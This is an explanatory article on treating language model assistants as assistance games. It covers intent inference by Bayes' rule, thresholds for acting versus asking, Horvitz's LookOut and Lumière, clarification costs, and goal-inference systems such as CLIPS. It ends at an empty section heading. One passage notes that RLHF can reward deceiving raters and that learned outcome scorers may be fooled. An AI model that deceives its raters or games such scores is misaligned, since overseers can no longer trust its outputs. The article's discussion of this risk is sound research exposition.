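# Language model assistants as assistance games: when to ask, when to act, and how to train for it

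## What does it mean to treat a conversation as an assistance game?

A language model assistant is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries them out by editing files or running code. It is built on a language model, a large neural network that developers usually train in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate replies that people wrote as examples of good help. In preference training, developers adjust it toward replies that human raters, or a model of those raters, prefer. The best-known form of this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls this sequence the dominant way of making general assistants and notes that the last stage aims at a high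 rating for a single reply.

An assistance game is a cooperative game, in the mathematical sense, in which the user and the assistant share one reward but only the user knows what it depends on. The assistant does well exactly when the user gets what they wanted, so it has to work out what that was.

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, gives an example of a misunderstood task in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. The user may have wanted the files sorted into folders, the old ones removed, or just an empty screen before a presentation. The request is underspecified, meaning that several intents could have produced it. An assistant can guess one intent and act on it, or it can ask the user. It can also look for an action that suits several intents, such as moving everything into one dated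 folder, which empties the screen without deleting anything.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines agents that research a question and write up the findings, distinguishes agents that state their guess as an assumption and proceed from agents that guess and show no sign of having noticed the gap in the request. The user can at least object to a stated assumption.

### The pieces of the game

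*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversational assistance game, a version of the assistance game that fits a conversation. The user and assistant take turns, starting with the user, and each turn is either a message or an action in the outside world.

| Piece | What it is | In the desktop example |
|---|---|---|
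| World state (w) | Everything outside the conversation that matters to the task | The files and where they lie |
| Conversation history (h) | All messages so far, in order | At first, only "clean up my desktop" |
| External actions | Moves that change the world and leave the history as it was | Moving or deleting a file |
| Messages | Requests, questions, answers, replies that do the job themselves, corrections, and messages that end the conversation | "Do you want anything deleted?" |
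| User intent (θ) | What the user wants from this interaction, hidden from the assistant | "Clear the screen before my ten o'clock call, but keep everything" |
| Goal reward (G) | How well the final state serves θ | High for an empty screen with every file intact |
| Cost (C) | What the exchange costs the user | Reading a question, typing an answer, putting up with a wrong action |

The shared reward is the goal reward minus the cost, R = G − C. The assistant and user receive the goal reward only when the conversation ends, and the same final desktop can earn a lot under one intent and nothing under another. The goal reward can also be partial, so an assistant can earn most of it without identifying the user's exact intent, θ, which is not the aim of the game. The costs are adjustable, so a user who hates questions can assign them a high cost.

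In this game, the intent θ is a sentence in ordinary language. Earlier assistance games mostly used a short list of possible goals, which is hard to imagine for a chat assistant that might get a request about tax law and then one about a birthday poem. Using sentences instead means that nobody can list every possible θ. θ is also drawn once, at the start, and stays fixed, though people do change their minds partway through a conversation.

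Who may end the conversation matters a great deal. In one variant, the game ends as soon as the assistant acts, so if it has mistakenly emptied the recycle bin, the error stands. In the other, the user looks at the result and either accepts it or sends a correction, a message that says what was wrong ("no, I only wanted the icons out of the way"), and the game continues. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumed the first variant. That assumption makes questions look more useful than they are, because it prevents the assistant from learning what the user meant through corrections.

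Laidlaw and colleagues claim a further advantage for assistance games over RLHF. Raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful replies, so training on their approval can reward deception, whereas in an assistance game the payoff depends on what the user really wants. This is right mathematically, but in practice nobody can give the assistant the true G, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model estimate it. A model that scores outcomes can presumably be fooled too, so how much of the advantage remains depends on how well the model scores them.

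### Where the framing came from

The idea is older than chat assistants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described an assistant that watches a person work towards a goal it cannot see, such as the folder a computer user is trying to reach by clicking through directories. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player who can choose to teach. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) argued that such an assistant works better than one that first learns what people want and only then acts. In *Assistance with large language models* (2022), Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied the framing to a large language model by fine-tuning GPT-3 to answer clear questions directly and to clarify vague ones first. Its answers were more accurate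 than those of a baseline that could not ask.

### From a game to a decision under uncertainty

In a game, one player's best move depends on how the other plays, even when both want the same thing. If a user always spells out anything destructive, the assistant can almost rule out deletion when that user says "clean up my desktop," but deletion remains possible if the request comes from someone who writes in three-word commands. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this as a distinctive feature of assistance games: what the assistant should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, meaning the rule by which the human picks actions in every situation and for every goal.

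The assistant therefore needs a user model, which describes how a user with a given intent would speak and act. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues specify this model in advance. In it, the user opens with a request, answers the assistant's questions, and, where the rules allow it, accepts or corrects what the assistant has done. A prompted language model generates the user's words.

Once the user model is fixed, the user becomes part of the environment and responds to the assistant's actions with known probabilities. The assistant is then the only decision-maker, and it can observe everything relevant except θ. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequence of choices in which each action changes the state of the world and brings some reward, but part of that state is hidden.

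The best strategy in a POMDP depends on a belief, here a probability distribution over the user's possible intents. Suppose that after the desktop request, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user wanting the files sorted, 0.3 to wanting old files gone, and 0.2 to wanting an empty screen. Some invented goal rewards can illustrate how the assistant would act on that belief.

| Action | If "sort" (0.5) | If "remove old files" (0.3) | If "empty screen" (0.2) | Expected reward |
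|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort into folders | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Delete old files | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Move everything into one dated folder | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

The dated folder is the best choice overall because it does reasonably well whatever the user meant, even though it is ideal only for the least probable intent. An assistant that optimised only for the most probable intent would choose sorting instead.

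The belief moves with every message, by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a user with intent θ would have sent this message

Say the user adds "quickly please, my call starts in five minutes". If the user model assigns that remark a probability of 0.02 under each of the first two intents and 0.3 under the third, the belief in "empty screen" rises from 0.2 to about 0.79, even though the user never mentioned the screen. This shift comes entirely from the user model, so if the model is bad, the same arithmetic can make the assistant confident in the wrong intent and lead it to produce the wrong desktop.

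Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player game has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so neither player needs to remember anything else about the past. This makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games in which both sides hold private information. But Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete even when actions have fully predictable effects. That puts the problem among the hardest a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Working systems approximate the best policy. For example, REVOIR, an algorithm by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, looks one exchange ahead.

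Fixing the user model has another drawback, which an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrates. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person acting for themselves alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. If the robot starts with all values of θ equally likely and expects people to act for themselves alone, it learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person had made one of each, at a loss of 0.04, the robot would have inferred that they hardly care which they get and made 50 of each, worth 50.

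The best joint strategy may require the human to act with the robot's inferences in mind. An assistant that solves the POMDP finds the best response to one assumed kind of user, but users might get more by phrasing their requests differently. This seems the right trade-off for a chat assistant, since its developers control how it is trained but not how people write their requests. But users adapt their wording to what they think the software understands, and a user model that ignores this will lead the assistant to misinterpret their requests.

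### How an assistant playing this game behaves

The reward doesn't have to explicitly include asking questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that sharing the reward is enough to give the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn. This prediction has some experimental support. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to seek information and answer questions on their own.

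In an assistance game, a question is worth asking only if the answer could affect what the assistant is likely to do. Shah gave a comic example on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. A household robot that tries to learn its owner's preferences before doing anything asks when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Every answer is informative about what she wants, but a robot that plans its questions and actions together doesn't ask about the aliens, because it is unlikely to need the answer. Likewise, the assistant doesn't need to ask whether the user with the cluttered desktop is about to present to clients or colleagues, because the screen needs to be empty either way.

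In an assistance game, the assistant can also choose when to ask a question. In another of Shah's examples, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached, and it does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A system that must finish learning before it starts acting cannot represent that plan.

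An assistant can learn more from a correction than its literal content. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being shown the design. In one episode, it builds the walls too tall. The human breaks a single block, and the assistant removes the others at that height because it treats the correction as evidence about the whole house, not as a command about one block. Similarly, in the desktop case, an assistant told "no, not the invoices" should hesitate over the receipts as well.

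An assistance game also gives the assistant a reason to be cautious while it is unsure of the goal, provided it will learn more later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the assistant learns the true reward only after some delay. The best policy trades off expected reward against the ability to serve a range of possible goals later. By that standard, moving files scores better than deleting them, without any special rule against deletion. If the assistant will never learn more than it knows now, keeping options open for its own future use has no value.

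The assistant also needs a roughly correct belief about the user's goal, because it has no reason to be cautious if it is sure of the wrong one. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of acting under uncertainty in a puzzle of doors, keys and gems. One assistant averaged the cost of each action over all the goals it considered possible. The other drew one goal at random from its belief and pursued that. The averaging assistant was safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach, because it kept both reachable. But in one problem where the inferences about the goal were wrong, averaging failed, while the assistant that picked goals at random sometimes helped by luck.

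### Not knowing what the user wants and not knowing the facts

The uncertainty here is about θ, the user's intent, and is easy to confuse with uncertainty about facts. The assistant can check whether a backup of the desktop files exists, but the disk contains at most hints about whether the user would miss those files. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) makes a similar distinction for question answering. It defines an ambiguous question as one that has different correct answers under different interpretations, while each clarified version has only one. A model may be able to produce all of those answers without being able to determine which one the user wants. When the question is clear but the model lacks the answer, asking the user is usually pointless, since the user asked because they did not know it.

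The standard definitions assume that uncertainty about the user's goal is separate from uncertainty about the world. Fern and colleagues let the assistant see the whole state of the world and hide only the goal, a simplification they say is not essential. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* drops that simplification and studies games in which the players may not see everything. An agent working on a real computer doesn't see everything either, and what it doesn't know about the computer affects how much its doubt about the goal matters. If a file has a backup, deleting it wrongly is an inconvenience and perhaps not worth a question, but if there is no backup, the same doubt about the user's intent is a good reason to stop and ask.

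Current models do not seem to distinguish the two very well. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave models ambiguous questions with and without retrieved documents. The documents made the questions easier to answer but made the models even less likely to ask what the user meant.

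## When should software act on its own, ask first, or do nothing?

The user with the cluttered desktop had asked for help, but software can also offer help that nobody requested. It then has to guess whether the person wants help, and what kind. In the 1990s, user interface researchers studied this problem under the name "mixed initiative", which means that either the person or the program may take the next step. They developed a rule simple enough to apply on paper. The program estimates the probability that the user has a certain goal and compares it with a threshold, which depends on how much a right guess would help and how much a wrong one would hurt.

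The main source for this rule is *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999). Horvitz developed it through LookOut, a Microsoft Research program built on Outlook, the email and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether to go ahead, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment for the user to edit.

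### The threshold

Write p for the probability that the user has the goal. The user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, which makes four outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The two expected utilities are:

acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

doing nothing: p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

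Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). Let H be the harm of acting when the user doesn't, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

p > H / (H + B)

In an invented example, opening the calendar has a utility of 100 if the user wants it and 0 if they don't, because it covers the email. Doing nothing has a utility of 100 if the user just wants to read, and 40 if they want the calendar, since they can still open it by hand. H is then 100 and B is 60, so the program should act when p is above 100/160, or 0.625.

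Horvitz then adds the option of asking. A question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action would, but when the user does want the action, asking first is a little worse than just doing it.

| Option | User wants it | User doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Ask | 80 | 70 | 70 + 10p |
| Do nothing | 40 | 100 | 100 − 60p |

Asking beats doing nothing when p is above 0.43 (70 + 10p > 100 − 60p), and acting beats asking when p is above 0.78 (100p > 70 + 10p). Between those two values, the program should ask. A question helps most at the old threshold of 0.625, where acting and doing nothing are both worth 62.5 and asking is worth 76.25.

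The values 80 and 70 cover everything that follows the question, including the right action after a "yes". Horvitz assigns them directly instead of deriving them from the answers a user might give, so we can't use the rule to tell a good question from a bad one.

### What moves the thresholds

Changing one or two utilities at a time shows what each of them does.

| Change to the example | Ask above | Act above | Act above, if asking is impossible |
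|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.625 |
| An unwanted action is worth −100 instead of 0 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Doing nothing when help is wanted is worth 10 instead of 40 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Every question costs the user 10 more | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.625 |
| All stakes are ten times higher, but a question costs the same | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.625 |

A more harmful mistake raises the bar for acting but gives no reason to ask less. Horvitz's own example is a user who is deep in another task, for whom an unwanted window is more disruptive. A large screen has the opposite effect, because the window covers less of what the user is looking at. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help costs more and the threshold for acting falls. (A hurried user may also resent questions more, which pulls the other way.)

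If the penalty for asking rises by 13.75 points, the range in which asking is best disappears and the program is back to the single threshold of 0.625. The last row of the table matters most for agents that can do real damage. A question takes the same few seconds to answer whether it concerns a calendar window or a company's database, so when the stakes rise and the penalty for asking doesn't, asking becomes the best choice almost everywhere. Multiplying every utility by ten, including the penalty for asking, would change nothing, because only the ratios matter.

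The rule treats "do nothing" as a final choice, although a program can also wait and offer help later. Horvitz's group recorded how long people looked at an email before they called up the scheduling service. The delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut waited longer before interrupting someone who was reading a long email. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) applied similar reasoning to notifications, weighing the harm of delaying an alert against the harm of interrupting.

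Several of Horvitz's twelve principles make wrong guesses less disruptive, which lowers H and so lets the program help more often. LookOut's questions disappeared if the user ignored them. When it couldn't determine a meeting's exact day, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing a day. It also kept an icon on the screen so that users could start the service themselves when it failed to offer help they wanted. The paper gives no controlled comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so it is more an argument for the design than evidence that it saved anyone time.

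### Lumière and the paperclip

The same group made the best-known attempt at unrequested help, and many people remember it as a disaster. Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993 and showed a prototype for Excel to the Office division in January 1994. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes the prototype and what became of it.

They began with an experiment in which hidden human experts played the part of the software. The experts sat in another room, watched a copy of the user's screen and typed advice, without knowing which tasks the user had been given. They could often work out what the user was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. Bad advice sidetracked users, who took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation that they had guessed the goal correctly, so they gave more of the same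 advice. Over time, the experts became more cautious and began to phrase their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

If an assistant updates its beliefs about a user by Bayes' rule, but its user model leaves out that people follow suggestions, it will count the effects of its own advice as evidence of what the user wanted.

The prototype monitored users for signs of trouble, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing a recent action. From these signs it inferred a probability distribution over about 40 kinds of problem the user might be having. It separately inferred the probability that the user would want help at that moment, and offered help only when that probability passed a threshold the user could adjust. If the user ignored the help window, it closed with the words "Sorry for the Bother...", according to Horvitz's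 web page on the *Lumiere Project*. The same help did not appear again until the system's estimate of the likely problems had changed.

In January 1997, Microsoft shipped a descendant of this prototype as the Office Assistant, an animated character that was by default a paperclip called Clippit, soon known as Clippy. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the product covered thousands of possible goals in each Office program, but with much shallower models. It kept no lasting profile of the user, did not consider their skill, and looked at only a few of their most recent actions. If the user typed a question, it ignored what they had just been doing. It also left out the part that decided when to offer help, so the results of the inference appeared only when the user asked for them.

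The expected-utility rule for interrupting people never reached the public. Clippy did appear uninvited, most famously when someone typed an address followed by "Dear", but if the product did not use the estimated probability that a user wanted help, some cruder trigger must have caused those appearances. This doesn't fit the popular story that Clippy showed the failure of Bayesian help.

Users complained that the Assistant interrupted them and that its advice didn't fit what they were doing. Fortune (2016) called it "almost universally reviled" and said Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001. For his Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different agents. He found that people's reactions to such agents also depended on how the software labelled them, whether they looked like characters, and whether they followed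 ordinary etiquette. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes him calling Clippy "almost a textbook case of what not to do".

Not quite everyone disliked Clippy. In Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, Steven Sinofsky wrote that the company still received letters from people who loved "the little guy". Clippy had so many problems at once that we can't tell how much of the anger came from the unrequested help itself.

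### From single offers to conversations and longer tasks

LookOut made one decision per email. Tim Paek and Horvitz extended the approach to spoken dialogue in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*. Their architecture, Quartet, treats grounding, the process by which speakers make sure they have understood each other, as a series of decisions under uncertainty. Repairing a misunderstanding and checking for one both take time and effort. Quartet represents uncertainty at four levels of a conversation, because mishearing a word requires a different repair from hearing every word but misunderstanding what the speaker meant. It aims to understand enough for the task at hand rather than to be certain. For example, a receptionist who is fairly sure which of two neighbouring offices a visitor wants can point down the corridor without asking.

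The hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues goes further by letting the assistant act many times while someone works towards a goal. They tested it with 12 computer science graduate students, who played two simple games.

In one game, the player crossed a grid of 49 cells to collect something such as wood or gold, and had to open a door at every step. The assistant could open a door in advance. It cut the player's actions by 55% with one planning method and by 51% with the other. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. These savings are measured against the shortest possible route without help, so they probably understate the benefit to players who wandered. Opening the wrong door left the player no worse off than opening none, so H and the threshold are both zero, and the assistant never had a reason to do nothing.

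The other game was a kitchen with eight recipes, where the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. The researchers did not let it pour them, because pouring can't be undone. The two methods saved 64% and 54% of the player's actions. The less successful method tended to wait until one recipe was far more probable than the others. This was too cautious, because the assistant couldn't make the worst mistakes.

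Neither method counted the value of gaining information. Each scored an action by its average value over the possible goals, as if the goal would be known after the next step, so a question would have scored as worthless. Fern and colleagues didn't include questions in these experiments, but they expected a small amount of looking ahead to handle them.

They also proved that simple guessing can do well if help never hurts and a user with a given goal always acts the same way. An assistant that always prepares for the most probable next action will then miss, on average, no more chances to help than the entropy of its initial belief about the goal, a measure of how spread out that belief is. With eight equally likely goals, it will miss at most three chances on average, because each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining probability.

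Their third test used 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, with a simulated user. The assistant suggested three folders and revised them after each click. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for an earlier predictor and 2.6 for the Windows default.

### What changes with a language model

All of these systems chose from a fixed list of goals. LookOut had one goal, the kitchen system had eight, and the folder assistant had 226. A language model can propose goals that no designer thought of, but nobody knows how much probability to assign to the goals it misses.

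A general assistant's probabilities are also less reliable. LookOut's classifier was trained on hundreds of examples of the exact decision it had to make, and it kept learning from its owner. A general assistant gets requests unlike any in its training data. If events it rates 80% likely happen only half the time, the difference between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.78 means very little.

The assumption that fails most completely is that the utilities can be set by hand. LookOut came with default values that users could change, and users could also set the two thresholds directly. That is reasonable for a program that does one thing. An agent that edits code, sends emails and buys things would need different values for every action, and its developers can't set them all in advance. Some actions also need a rule about permission that doesn't depend on an estimate of what the user would like.

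Despite all this, the rule still holds in its general form, and so does the advice to limit the harm from mistakes. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven programmers about a prototype that offered unrequested advice. The programmers asked for much the same things that Horvitz had recommended. They preferred several small changes to one large one, and they wanted a small notice that they could accept or dismiss before a chat window opened.

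### Unrequested help from language models

Most people who encounter unrequested help today do so in programming tools. Many of these tools suggest a continuation in grey text, which the programmer can accept or type over. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a widely used tool, and proposes hiding suggestions that a model predicts developers will reject.

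Showing code suggestions can be worthwhile even if programmers reject 70% of them. If every accepted suggestion was wanted and every rejected one was not, the threshold rule favors showing them all as long as H / (H + B) is below 0.3, which means that an unwanted suggestion does less than about 43% as much harm as a wanted one does good. Grey text that the programmer can ignore may well meet this condition, but a pop-up assistant like Microsoft's Clippy probably wouldn't.

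Kuo and colleagues then tested a more intrusive kind of help in real work. Their tool, ProAIDE, offered advice on code quality inside Fleet, a programming environment made by JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it on their own projects for five working days, and it offered help 229 times, at three kinds of moment.

| When ProAIDE offered help | Offers | Developer opened it | Developer dismissed it |
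|---|---|---|---|
| After an ambiguous request to the AI editor | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |
| After the developer committed finished code | 155 | 52% | not given here |

Offers made after a developer rejected an edit did worst, and one developer compared them to advertising. A rejected edit is good evidence that the developer still needs something, so p should be high, but people were probably in the middle of a task and already knew what they wanted to do next, which made the interruption disruptive. An interruption is less disruptive when a developer commits code, because a commit marks the end of a piece of work.

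The study doesn't prove that timing was the cause, because the offers after a commit also contained a different kind of advice, a review of the finished code. Developers also may not have benefited from the offers they opened, and only 27% of the participants rated the suggestions as reliable. Developers responded to suggestions after an average of 45 seconds in chats the tool had started and 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves, but they may save their harder problems for the chats they start.

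An interruption in a group conversation disrupts several people at once. *ProACT* (2026) describes an agent that decides at every turn whether to message the whole group or stay silent. It should speak only if the discussion shows signs of breaking down and its message is likely to help, and it should stay silent when the group is resolving the problem itself. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) replayed group chats to language models and compared when they spoke with the moments people had judged ideal. The models tended to speak too early.

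In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements of how much attention interruptions take. They tested eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks, with another model playing a customer who revealed preferences only when asked. They counted each question as taking at least one unit of the customer's attention. They added up to one unit if the question was hard to read, and up to another if the agent could have found the answer itself or didn't need it. A judge model scored both additions.

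To check this measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. In 75% of the cases where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher computed burden more tiring. The length of the questions predicted their choices barely better than chance, so pointless questions caused most of the fatigue. The annotators were reading transcripts, though, and a customer trying to return a pair of shoes may be less patient.

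The researchers then limited how many questions an agent could ask.

| Limit on questions | Attention cost saved | Task reward lost (out of 100) | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The paper's main result is that agents with a limit keep 86–94% of their reward. This makes the limits look better than they are, because agents that ask nothing already earn much of that reward. The last column is a fairer measure. A limit of three is worthwhile only for users who would give up more than about two points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost. Other users do better with an agent that asks freely. Simply telling the models to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%.

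Models also differed in how much they gained from each question. On telecom support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. If one unit of attention is worth three points of reward, the rate Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

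Evidence from Zhang and colleagues also supports Horvitz's principle that a program should remember recent interactions. They had agents review each question before asking it. When the agents kept a record of what the customer had already said, the review reduced the demand on the customer's attention by another 13%, with little loss of reward. Without that record, the agents discarded good and bad questions alike, and they received less reward than agents that skipped the review and took up the same amount of the customer's attention.

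## How can an assistant keep track of what the user might want?

Every rule for choosing between acting and asking needs a probability for each thing the user might want. LookOut learned its single probability from example emails, but a general assistant has to come up with the possible goals and estimate how probable each one is.

Bayes' rule, which updated the belief about the desktop request, covers the probabilities. Written in full for a candidate goal g and a message u from the user, it is:

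P(g | u) = P(u | g) × P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) × P(g′)

P(g) is the assistant's belief in goal g before the message. P(u | g) is the likelihood of the message u under that goal, which the user model provides. The sum runs over all the candidate goals, so the new beliefs add up to 1.

The likelihood is hard to get because it requires a probability for a whole sentence. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to role-play a person who wants g, then checks how probable the user's actual words are in that role.

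In one of their examples, the candidates are "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the user says "I'd like something sweet". With invented numbers, the update looks like this:

| Candidate | Belief before | Likelihood of the message | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 0.20 | 0.0010 | 0.00020 | 0.71 |
| Noodles | 0.80 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.29 |

The likelihoods are tiny because people can phrase a wish in many ways, but only their ratio matters. Someone who wants cocoa is ten times as likely to send this message as someone with the other goal, so the odds change from four to one against cocoa to five to two in its favour. If the user then adds "and quickly, please", the odds stay the same because that phrase is equally likely under both goals.

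### CLIPS: combining words with actions

Users also reveal their goals by what they do. The puzzle of doors, keys and gems in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* was a test of CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), which uses both kinds of evidence. CLIPS assumes that people produce their actions and instructions in four steps:

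1. The person has one goal from a known list. CLIPS starts by giving every goal the same probability.
2. The person works out a plan for both players, usually an efficient one. An adjustable setting controls how often people stray from the best move.
3. The person carries out their own part and expects the assistant to do the rest.
4. At some point the person speaks. They pick a few important steps from the plan, such as handing over a certain red key, and put them into ordinary words.

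The language model handles only the wording in the last step. Its prompt pairs a few formal commands with matching sentences, and from these examples it scores how probable the user's sentence is for any given command. CLIPS then works backwards from the moves and sentences to the likely goals. It computes a plan for every goal, multiplies the goal's weight by the probability of each move and each sentence, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Since several commands could produce the same sentence, it adds up their contributions.

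In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and CLIPS infers that the person wants three of each. In a gem puzzle, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, so CLIPS fetches both keys.

CLIPS doesn't count the assistant's own moves as evidence about the person's plan. If it did, an assistant that hadn't moved yet could take its own inaction as a sign that the plan didn't need help. The hidden experts in the Lumière experiment made a similar mistake with their own advice.

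The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator. They also asked 100 people to judge 15 gem puzzles each.

| | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Share of the correct help chosen, gems | Probability given to the true goal, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.85 | not tested |
| CLIPS using words only | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
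| CLIPS using actions only | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.26 | not tested |

The evidence that combining words with actions helps is convincing, because the reduced versions of CLIPS are otherwise the same program. The probabilities CLIPS assigned to the possible goals also correlated at 0.93 with people's average judgements. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, barely beat guessing evenly among the four gems, which would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. That comparison matters less now, because GPT-4V is several generations old and saw only the final frame of each animation.

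CLIPS's designers wrote by hand the rules of each world, the actions worth mentioning and the possible goals, which were four gems or between 6 and 12 household tasks. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) presents CLIPS as a way to avoid hand-specified goals, but this seems too generous. The language model let people phrase their instructions freely, but CLIPS still checked a handwritten list of goals one by one.

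CLIPS also can't ask questions. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a later system for robots that asks questions and infers a person's goal from their words and actions, without a predefined set of goals. When someone who wants a quick Italian dinner puts pasta in the pot, the robot asks whether they want red or white sauce before it fetches the tomato.

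### Goals that grow and shift

Suppose an assistant is buying ingredients for a cake. The user starts with "buy cake ingredients", then asks for a vanilla cake for 12, adds "no dairy" in reply to a question, and later names a brand they prefer. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that standard assistance games assume the user's goal comes from a set known in advance and stays the same until the end, and that both assumptions fail in conversation. The conversational game of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues drops only the first assumption, because its θ can be any sentence but never changes.

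Ma and colleagues drop both in their Open-Universe Assistance Game. The name comes from a type of POMDP in which the number of objects is unknown, as in a shop with no stock list. Ma and colleagues treat the number of goals as unknown in the same way. Instead of a single θ, the game has a set of goals that can gain and lose members from one turn to the next, with a probability for how it changes. The reward is the number of current goals that the state of the world satisfies, and a goal leaves the set once the assistant has met it.

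An assistant's beliefs can differ greatly depending on whether it allows for preferences to change. Suppose that after "no dairy", the assistant thinks there is a 0.01 probability that the user accepts butter. The user then says "actually, butter is fine", which is 100 times as likely to come from someone who accepts butter as from someone who doesn't. If the assistant assumes preferences can't change, the two statements cancel out and the probability rises only to 0.50, even though the user has just given a plain answer. If it allows a 10% chance that the preference flipped between the two messages, the probability rises to 0.92.

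Current language models have trouble dropping old requests. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested models on tool use, code, databases and mathematics, in conversations where the user made a simple change of plan partway through. Models often treated a requirement as still in force after the user had replaced it. Sometimes they made mistakes even when the user only mentioned a possible change and then rejected it, leaving the task unchanged.

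Counting satisfied goals is a crude reward because "no dairy" counts for no more than a favourite brand, even if the user has an allergy. An empty cart satisfies "no dairy", so a rule that removes goals once they are met would remove this one before the assistant bought anything. The formalism could give goals different weights and keep some permanently, but someone would have to choose the weights and decide which goals to keep.

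### GOOD: proposing, pruning and ranking goals

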